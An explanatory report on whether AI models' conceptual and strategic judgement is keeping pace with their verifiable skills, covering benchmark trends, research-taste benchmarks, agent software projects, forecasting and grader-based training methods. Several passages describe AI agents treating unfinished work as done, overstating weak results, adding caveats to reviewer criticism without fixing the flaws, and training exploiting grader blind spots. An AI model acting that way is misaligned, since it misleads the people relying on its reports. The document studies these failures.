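### Comparing trends on different scales

A general measure of AI progress would help show whether conceptual reasoning is improving more slowly than other skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year.

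Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group, using only models that set a new record for their group when they came out. There were 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Fable 5 in June 2026. The reasoning line also starts higher, at 137.3 when o1-mini came out, compared with about 132.6 for the non-reasoning line at that time. That gap equals roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

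However, we can't compare 14 ECI points a year with the annual rise in the CRI, because the units are unrelated. Epoch AI set the ECI scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had put them 40 points apart instead of 20, the same progress would be 28 points a year. A CRI point is a hundredth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and the CRI has a ceiling, unlike the ECI.

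Reasoning models improved about 2.3 times as fast as earlier models on the ECI. This ratio has no units, so multiplying every score by a constant would not change it. But it assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of skill at planning experiments, shows how much the choice of scale can affect the measured trend. Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while another AI agent wrote the code. One measure was the compute multiplier, which is 2 if a model reaches a human expert's score with half the computing power. The best models' multiplier used to double every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every 3 months. When performance was measured by final scores instead, it doubled every 14.6 months,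 with no acceleration.

Both results can be true if extra experiments bring diminishing returns. For example, doubling the computing power might add 4 points to a weak result but only 1 point to a strong one. A 4-point improvement would then be equivalent to doubling the computing power at the bottom of the scale and multiplying it by 16 at the top. Steady progress in points would therefore appear to accelerate when measured as the equivalent increase in computing power.

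The CRI and the ECI have both risen roughly linearly since late 2024, but this doesn't show that conceptual reasoning has kept pace. A more informative comparison would be how the two indexes rank the same models, or how long models take to get from typical human to expert performance on each.

### Does longer thinking help?

In their 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models judged arguments better with extra thinking. They looked at pairs of critiques of the same text and measured how often a model ranked the worse one higher, giving more weight to worse mistakes:

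error on a text = sum of |difference in expert ratings| over wrongly ordered pairs / number of pairs

If a model ranked the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument above the correct one, that pair would add about 1 to the sum. Misordering two critiques of nearly equal quality would add almost nothing. The average error was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.080 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's error was slightly less than half that of random ratings.

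The researchers compared ten models with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the error for six models, raised it for three and made no difference for one. On average, it lowered the error by 0.001, while the margin of error on each result was about 0.02. The researchers had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess was that models learn to think mainly through training on mathematics and code, and that this doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

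The comparison is a weak test of that guess, because the models wrote out an analysis even when the thinking mode was off. Opus 4's rating of the mistaken critique, for example, goes through all seven dimensions, with a paragraph on most of them. The experiment therefore measures how much extra thinking helps models that already reason step by step.

Most of the ten pairs compare the same model with and without thinking. Any effect of reinforcement learning on the model's judgement would be present in both settings, so the small differences don't show that reinforcement learning had no effect.

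### Choosing between research proposals

A researcher needs to recognise a bad argument but also to choose between two plans that both look reasonable. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), tested whether models make such choices as experienced AI safety researchers do. They built the benchmark in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests had missed.
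2. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

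To estimate human performance, they compared these choices with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and the two agreed 77% of the time. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers had agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. The benchmark therefore covers the minority of cases where experts share a view.

The team studied recordings of the discussions and attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave. They attributed another 21% to differences in how the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% to one of the researchers misreading the proposal.

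Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, more than any other model. None of the other 18 models did detectably better or worse than chance. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

If 19 models guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60%, so Fable 5's 60% could be luck. But longer reasoning raised its score from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time, which makes luck a less likely explanation. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats, so the 2025 finding about longer thinking still held for most models a year later.

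#### Why the models did badly

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the original question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, models did 17 points better on the pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

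This bias may explain most of Fable 5's shortfall. According to the forum post about *TASTE*, Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have chosen correctly on only about 4 of the other 18. Random guessing would get about 9 right, so Fable 5 seems to have applied a consistent standard that the researchers didn't share.

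Readers of the post objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers discussed their judgements and the models didn't. A member of the team agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but argued that a capable reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time in a better way than imitating such a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 had no web search, so neither side had much chance to reach a considered view.

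The way the proposals were produced could also have made the test unusually hard for models. Before any researcher saw them, Opus 4.6 repeatedly generated batches of proposals and kept those it rated highest. This removed many of the differences in quality that a similar model could detect. LMCA, by contrast, includes many weak critiques, and a model can earn credit by spotting them. This may partly explain why models improved steadily on LMCA but did little better than chance on *TASTE*.

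Baig and colleagues tested models released up to July 2026. A more capable model would not necessarily score higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what a user wants. This is an impression from use, but such a weakness could lower a model's score on a test of what researchers prefer.

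#### When results can settle the question

Models do much better at research when experiments provide feedback. Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human expert attempts on *TasteVal*, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TASTE* asked models to judge a plan by reading it, whereas *TasteVal* let them run experiments and use each result to choose the next one. *TasteVal* also fixed the research problems in advance, so models didn't have to decide which were worth solving.

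Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Researchers have established standards for judging whether a study's design can answer its question, but they agree far less on whether the question was worth asking.

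In the forum discussion, one of the *TASTE* developers drew the same distinction between research taste in easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify settings. The developer expected companies to build benchmarks for the easy-to-verify settings and optimise for them by default. It is uncertain how far the resulting skill would transfer, but the developer suspected that models would already be much stronger if progress on one hard-to-verify benchmark readily improved the rest.

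### Which stage of training produced the gains?

A new model usually differs from the last one in size, pretraining data, mid-training and post-training, so the rise in CRI scores can't show which training stage was responsible.

The timing provides a weak clue. CRI scores have risen steadily since about the time the first reasoning models appeared, as we would expect if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also improved conceptual reasoning. But developers were improving their pretraining data over the same period, and one of the largest early gains came from a model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning:

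| Model | Released | Type | ECI | Error in ranking critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Non-reasoning | 129.1 | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Non-reasoning | 134.3 | 0.103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 | 0.080 |

On the ECI, o1 scored more than 8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was no better at ranking critiques. It was not clearly worse either, since the difference in their errors is within the margin of error. A model can therefore be ahead of another in general ability without being ahead in conceptual judgement, at least when the two come from different companies.

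Anthropic had released an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Cooper and colleagues tested both versions with a second measure, which averages the errors in a model's ratings across the dimensions. The error fell from 0.357 for the June version to 0.290 for the October one, almost half the way to GPT-5's 0.211. The two versions share a name and came out four months apart, so they may well share a base model, in which case the gain came from later training. Part of the gain could come from the model using the rating scale more like the experts do. The later training could also have included RLVR, since developers can use it on models that don't write long chains of thought.

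Pairs of models known to share a base provide cleaner evidence. Mistral made its reasoning model Magistral Small by giving Mistral Small 3.1 further training on reasoning, including reinforcement learning. This clearly improved its performance on general benchmarks, raising its ECI from 127.7 to 134.2, which would have taken about a year at the rate of the earlier non-reasoning models. Its error in ranking critiques fell from 0.165 to 0.150, but each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.02, so we can't tell whether the training helped it judge arguments. Mistral Small 3.1 also ranked critiques little better than chance, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

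Post-training can also hide an ability that a model already has. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model trained to please users may become a worse judge, and that safety training might make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Training models to follow instructions could likewise cause their tendency to favour proposals that answer the question directly. If a company corrects such a habit, the model's score rises even though its reasoning has not improved.

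To separate the stages, a developer could combine old and new pretraining with old and new post-training and test all four models. Suppose they got these CRI scores:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Old pretraining** | 50 | 55 |
| **New pretraining** | 58 | 70 |

Of the total gain of 20 points, new pretraining alone adds 8 and new post-training alone adds 5. The other 7 appear only when the developer changes both, for example because rewards work better on a model that already produces some good arguments. The change in pretraining therefore accounts for 8 points (40%) if we count it first, but 15 points (75%) if we count it second. So even with perfect data, there may be no single answer to how much of the progress came from pretraining.

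## What models do well and badly in real work

A benchmark gives a model a question that someone has already framed, and the model usually needs only minutes to answer it. A long project also tests whether the model can set sensible goals, notice its own mistakes and tell when the work is good enough. Researchers who have watched models on such projects report that the models can do months' worth of software development when a computer can check the results, but often make poor decisions when it can't. Some of this difference arises while the models are working, so a bias in training may not fully explain it.

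### Large software projects

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described several such trials in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Greenblatt ran models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, which can write files, run programs and act on the results. A coordinating program managed the agents and made up for their tendency to stop too early. Greenblatt then estimated how long people would have needed to make the same progress:

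| Work | Can the agents check it easily? | Progress, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Two software projects, each needing perhaps 3 to 30 person-years | Yes | 3 to 12 months |
| Improving an AI research result that was already well optimised | Yes | A few days to just over a week |
| Fairly straightforward AI safety research | Only partly | A day to a few weeks at a time |

In one software project, the agents beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. The other project looked likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to build and how to measure progress. The agents sometimes chose bad priorities or treated the work as finished before trying any serious improvements, but could recover by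 continuing to work.

Greenblatt did not name the projects, so nobody else can check the estimates. However, early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, which METR helped produce, are consistent with them. In April 2026, agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program.

The research task shows that models can struggle even when results are easy to check. Because earlier work had already found the obvious improvements, further progress depended on good ideas. The agents were poor at thinking of ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

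METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's software tasks at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Greenblatt estimates that models' horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need no new ideas. For Opus 4.6, that would be 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. The confidence interval alone gives a range of under 3 weeks to 33 weeks, and Greenblatt thinks the true ratio could be well over 100. The horizon for 90% success is much shorter.

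### Checking work along the way

Greenblatt had expected a ratio of only about 4, and attributes the error to overlooking that easy checks help both during training and afterwards. In training, developers can use them to reward the model and to compare training methods. Later, while working on a task, the model can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat until it runs out of time or money.

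The second advantage needs no bias in training at all. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task only 8% of the time if it can't detect its mistakes. Now suppose a test exposes every mistake and the model can try each step up to three times:

chance of getting a step right = 1 − 0.05³ = 0.999875

chance of completing the task = 0.999875⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

The model is equally skilled in both cases. So even if training had improved its philosophy and programming by the same amount, it could still be far more successful at programming.

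This calculation assumes that the tests catch every mistake and that the model doesn't repeat the same one. A model that has misunderstood its task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding, although having several models write tests separately reduces this risk. The method also works only if the agent can see what needs fixing and improve the work gradually. An agent rewriting a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, but when it rereads its essay on free will, it has to rely on the same judgement that produced any mistakes.

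Greenblatt ranks tasks by how well models do them, from best to worst:

1. Tasks that the model can easily and cheaply check for itself
2. Tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but the model can't easily check while working
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check

Greenblatt has the impression that the gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. Developers can reward success in both of the first two groups, so this suggests that being able to check work while doing it matters more than rewards in training. If so, the contrast between programming and philosophy in real work greatly exaggerates any bias in training.

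However, Greenblatt gives no scores for the three groups, and the two advantages are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on programming tasks probably teaches a model to write tests, read error messages and keep trying. A base model with access to the same tests would probably use them less effectively.

The same difficulty affects Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in the same way on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this setup. Models also have fewer ways to check their work without tools, which could itself limit their progress. Epoch AI could easily have missed a change in the trend, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

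### Judgement in open-ended research

METR (2026) saw a similar contrast when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgement with people's more directly. It included tasks that depend on judgement as well as longer software tasks. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

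The result on philosophical arguments is the more informative of the two because it compares models and people on the same task. A count of zero useful evaluations doesn't show how close the models came to producing a useful one, or how many outside experts' evaluations METR's staff would have found useful.

#### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at a whole research project instead of a single judgement. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credits for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

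The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to the original authors', but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

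The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their studies.

The agents had a way to recognise poor work but couldn't improve it enough. A failed software test usually points to a specific fault, and rerunning it shows whether the fault has gone. But if a reviewer calls a study unconvincing, the agent still has to think of a better one, so a better judge would solve only part of the problem in open-ended research.

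Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. This result makes it less likely that one model or its software caused the failures, but it doesn't show how models perform on a wider range of questions.

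#### Possible causes of poor judgement

Greenblatt also found that poor judgement was the main obstacle to automating small research projects. Agents made bad choices or treated their results as good when they weren't. Greenblatt could often compensate by making them work much more thoroughly, but this led them to do a lot of low-value work.

Greenblatt thinks models' judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. This may be because judgement comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same subject, and doesn't carry over well between subjects. In subjects where developers do little reinforcement learning, judgement would then improve mostly through pretraining, which Greenblatt guesses is advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

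This account fits the neutrality argument, but Greenblatt offers it as one possible explanation and hasn't tested it. It could also be true if pretraining improved judgement about software more than judgement about ethics.

Greenblatt suspects that flawed rewards in reinforcement learning explain part of what looks like stupidity when models work on research projects. A model that has learned to make its work look finished might stop early even if it could do better. The unspent budgets in Kirgis and colleagues' study fit this explanation, but they could equally reflect a poor sense of time and money.

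Models may also lack the deep familiarity that people gain from working on something for years. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt estimated that after an hour with a large body of code, a model can understand it about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. An experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running may depend on similar familiarity.

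Greenblatt expects decisions about very large experiments to be among the hardest parts of AI research to automate. A developer can try thousands of small training runs but only a few of the largest, so a model has little chance to learn from its mistakes.

### Mathematics and forecasting

Checking helps most in mathematics, because a program can verify a finished proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open mathematical problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

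Even in mathematics, some work is harder to check. In the interview, Patel objected that AI had settled specific conjectures but had not produced a new way of thinking comparable to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Greenblatt replied that this was a difference of degree, because models had already found interesting constructions and connections. Founding group theory, Greenblatt added, was among the greatest achievements in mathematics.

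Forecasting falls between checkable and fuzzy tasks, because developers can reward accurate forecasts but a model can't check a forecast while making it. If models did well only when they could check their own work, they should be poor forecasters.

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in October. Luck can help decide who wins a single contest, so a comparison of teams is more informative. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson calls a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

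Models can therefore improve quickly on a task even when nobody can check the answer for months. The results don't show whether pretraining or later rewards for accurate forecasts caused the improvement.

Forecasting also covers only part of strategic reasoning. A forecaster might estimate the chance that a government will lift an export restriction this year, but a rival government needs to know how that chance would change if it retaliated, negotiated or did nothing. Only the forecast for the response it chooses can be scored, because the other responses are never tried.

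### Is the gap growing?

METR's results partly support Wei Dai's view that AI abilities are skewed even more than human abilities towards short tasks that are easy to verify. Models complete software tasks that would take experts weeks, but they are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The word "short" fits the evidence less well. An expert can rate a brief critique of an argument in a few minutes, while Greenblatt's agents did months' worth of software development. Length seems to matter mainly when a model can't catch its mistakes, because the mistakes then build up. Forecasting fits this pattern, since making a forecast is quick even if the answer takes a year to arrive. Wei Dai's claim describes the skew without explaining it, so it is compatible with both biased training and the advantage of being able to check work during a task.

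In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the stronger claim that there is a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite rapid progress on checkable tests and the two rejected papers. All three also worked on the study of those papers, so that study isn't independent support for their view. Two rejections at about the same time can show that a gap exists, but to show that it has grown, researchers would need to give similar open-ended projects to models from different years.

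Evidence from inside AI companies covers a longer period but is less direct. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with task lengths estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models handled in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks models could handle at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

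These ratios don't isolate the effect of checkability. Real work often comes with vague instructions and depends on unwritten knowledge, even when the result is easy to check. The estimates also convert scores on a general index into task lengths, which adds uncertainty. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt estimated that METR's tasks and typical work at AI companies differed by only a factor of two or three, with no sign that the gap was growing rapidly. That figure was for 50% success, so the two comparisons could differ partly because high reliability is especially hard to achieve in real work.

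Fuzzy skills can improve even if the gap widens. Greenblatt told Patel that it is difficult to name a hard-to-check subject in which models have not improved a lot since GPT-4.

#### Progress that a pass-or-fail verdict can hide

The August 2026 replication experiment suggests that some apparent stagnation comes from how people judge the work. Twelve models tried to reproduce a published 2018 AI safety experiment on debate, in which a small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two opponents take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

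Each model made three attempts to meet the 14 requirements. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders where the hardest code should have been. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the opponents into partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts largely succeeded.

Simple arithmetic shows how steady progress can look sudden. If a model meets each requirement independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all 14 is:

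| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A count of complete successes would barely change as the chance of meeting each requirement rose from 50% to 80%. METR's verdict that none of the models' evaluations were useful could hide a similar improvement.

But the experiment covers only one task and 36 attempts, and every model came from OpenAI. With three attempts per model, success rates are very uncertain. A model that succeeds only 37% of the time would succeed in all three attempts about one time in 20. The task was also mostly programming, and newer models may have been trained on more text about the original experiment.

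The result shows that pass-or-fail grading can hide progress, but it doesn't show that this is happening in philosophy or strategy. A model might steadily meet more of the requirements for a good research paper and still fail to choose a question worth answering. Only graded measurements over time can show whether models are making hidden progress in these fields or none at all. Benchmarks of conceptual reasoning show steady gains, but mainly in judging arguments that people or other models wrote.

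Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. Their reviewers scored quality, clarity, significance and originality separately, so later rounds could show progress even if the agents' papers are still rejected. In the first round, one of these papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 for clarity.

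## Where progress in conceptual and strategic reasoning could come from

Scores on benchmarks of conceptual reasoning are rising, so something in current training already improves it. Developers could try to speed this up by changing the text that models learn from, by rewarding thoughts that help a model predict ordinary text, or by using language models as graders. They could also rely on training in mathematics and code to improve conceptual reasoning. How well each approach works depends partly on what models learned in pretraining.

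### Better text to learn from

Developers can keep scaling up pretraining, and a larger model should predict arguments better, along with other kinds of text. But this gives developers little control over which skills improve most, and progress may be slow if Greenblatt is right that pretraining is advancing more slowly than AI overall.

Developers could instead add training text that shows more of the thinking behind good arguments. One proposal is to record philosophers' discussions and train models on the transcripts. These would include the failed objections and changes of mind that published papers usually leave out, so a model could lower its loss by learning to predict whether a speaker will defend a claim or withdraw it.

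People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 200 tokens, so an hour of discussion gives about 12,000 tokens. Filling 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would take almost 5 million hours of recordings. Filling 1% of its mid-training text would take about 83,000 hours, which 100 groups could record in ten months if each recorded 20 hours a week. Transcripts therefore make more sense as mid-training data than as pretraining data.

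A model trained on transcripts would still learn to predict what the speakers say, including their mistakes. A confident speaker can win a discussion with a bad argument, and people may talk differently when they know they are being recorded. Ministers and company directors also have strong reasons not to share recordings of their strategy meetings.

No published experiment seems to have tested such transcripts. Developers who tested them only on a base model might discard them too early, because the small reasoning dataset in Akter and colleagues' study showed a benefit only after fine-tuning.

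### Rewards computed from ordinary text

A model can also get more practice at reasoning from text that developers already have. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, tested the idea of rewarding a model's thoughts by how much they help it predict the next token. Reinforcement Learning Pre-training (RLP) works as follows:

1. Choose a position in a document and give the model only the text before it.
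2. Have the model write several thoughts about what comes next. The team settled on 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each.
3. After each thought, record the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next.
4. Record the probability that a second copy of the model gives to the same token without any thought.
5. Subtract the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first. The result is the thought's reward.
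6. Make the thoughts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
7. Move the second copy 0.1% of the way towards the current model, then repeat.

Suppose the next word in an essay is "duty", and the second copy gives it a probability of 0.2. The model writes four thoughts, after which it gives "duty" probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The rewards are 0.69, 0, 0 and −0.69, with an average of 0. Step 6 uses this formula, where G is the number of thoughts:

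advantage = G/(G − 1) × (reward − average reward)

The advantages are 0.92, 0, 0 and −0.92. The algorithm makes the first thought more likely and the last less likely, and does not adjust the other two.

The second copy has to change, because otherwise it would soon be too different from the model for a fair comparison. It changes slowly because, if it matched the model at every step, the rewards could shrink towards zero and encourage the model to find tricks.

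On average, the reward equals the amount by which thinking lowers the model's prediction loss. RLP therefore has the same aim as ordinary pretraining.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave models with and without RLP identical post-training, which included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their average scores on mathematics and science tests were:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
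|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| The same, with more ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| The same, with RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| The same, with RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

RLP's lead over the original models shrank after post-training, from 5.7 points to 3.2 for the smaller model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the larger one, although the team say the gains compound. The models apparently learn much of the same thing from post-training as from RLP. The larger model also started no better than guessing on GPQA, so part of what it learned from RLP may have been to think before answering a test question.

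RLP raised scores even when the training text was not mathematical, which is the more interesting result for fuzzy tasks. In a separate set of short runs, the average score was 34.2 without RLP. It was 41.4 after RLP training on competition mathematics, 41.7 after training on academic papers and 42.1 after training on question-and-answer text from web pages. RLP also scored higher than ordinary pretraining that used the same computing power and 35 times as many tokens (43.4 against 38.0).

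All of these tests have answer keys, so they show that general text can improve checkable skills, but not how RLP affects skill at argument. In an essay, RLP rewards thoughts that help predict the author's next word. The thought "This author follows Kant, so the next word is probably *duty*" could get as much reward as one that works out what the author's premises imply.

The team also trained on one randomly chosen token per document. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token essay depend on following the argument, a randomly chosen token has a 1% chance of being one of them. Developers could instead choose positions where thinking should matter more, such as the start of a reply to an objection. They could also choose tokens that are hard to predict, as an earlier method did, though this would include tokens such as unusual names, where thinking may not help.

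### Language models as graders

RLP can't reward an argument that is better than the author's. A grader can, if it recognises the improvement.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe a method called RLLM, in which one language model grades another. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems whose answers simple programs can't reliably check, for example because two formulas can look different but mean the same thing.

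The team first trained the grader, a 32-billion-parameter model. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 16 times and a 120-billion-parameter model label the attempts as right or wrong. The grader then trained on 18,774 of these attempts. For each one, it wrote out its reasoning and gave a score, and it received a reward of 1 if the score matched the label.

Next, they used the grader's scores as rewards to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 problems. The grader had no answer key at this stage. The team then tested the trained model on five mathematics competitions with numerical answers, which are easy to check. The results depended heavily on who had done the grading:

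| Grader | Average score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best of three conventional reward models | 36.1 |
| The 1.7-billion-parameter model itself | 38.8 |
| 120-billion-parameter model, not trained to grade | 41.3 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, not trained to grade | 41.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, trained to grade | 43.4 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reached only 39.6, even though it had a checking program, an answer key and problems that were easier to check. So a good grader without an answer key can be more useful than an automatic check, perhaps because it can find mistakes in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

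Two of the team's findings would make the method harder to use for philosophy. First, the grader had to be much stronger than the model it graded, and a company training the best model in the world has no stronger model to use. Second, when the team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to grade its own attempts, it scored 37.8 after further training, slightly lower than without the grading practice.

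The grader also had to practise on the right model's attempts. Graders that had practised on other models' attempts produced scores of 41.1 and 40.4, below the 41.9 from a grader with no practice. A grader trained on a fixed collection of philosophical arguments might likewise do badly on a new model's arguments, even if it did well on held-out examples from the collection.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried open-ended requests, for which the 1.7-billion-parameter model compared pairs of its own responses, judging each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first response. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, about the same as with the best conventional reward model (43.0%). On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, its win rate rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, compared with 15.8% using one conventional reward model. Other language models judged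 these tests, so the trained model may have learned what such models rate highly.

#### How much do wrong grades matter?

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Good answers then score 0.7 higher than bad ones on average, compared with 1 under a perfect grader. Learning is slower, but it still goes in the right direction. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough: LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards* (2026) takes this more optimistic view of imperfect graders.

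The calculation assumes that the grader's errors don't depend on how an answer is written. If one kind of bad answer always fools the grader, it scores higher than an honest attempt, and training makes it more common.

Training with a flawed checker can make a model worse. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems with different checkers. The best checker raised the average score from 13.3 to 31.8. A small model built for checking answers lowered it from 13.3 to 9.5, although it had agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of difficult cases. On simpler problems, the choice of checker made little difference, with average scores between 28.7 and 30.5.

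Having the grader reason before it gives a score may help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary graders in controlled experiments on tasks without checkable answers. The models trained with the two kinds of grader differed substantially when a stronger judge assessed them.

#### A judge trained on philosophical arguments

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applied the idea of a trained grader to the expert ratings in LMCA, the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning, then averaged the digits according to their probabilities:

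predicted rating = Σₖ k × pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of the digit k. Fine-tuning on the average alone could go wrong. The model could rate a middling critique 4.5 by giving 0 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each. The researchers therefore spread the target over nearby digits in the shape of a bell curve and trained the model to match it:

target qₖ = exp(−(k − r)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(j − r)²/2σ²)

loss = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

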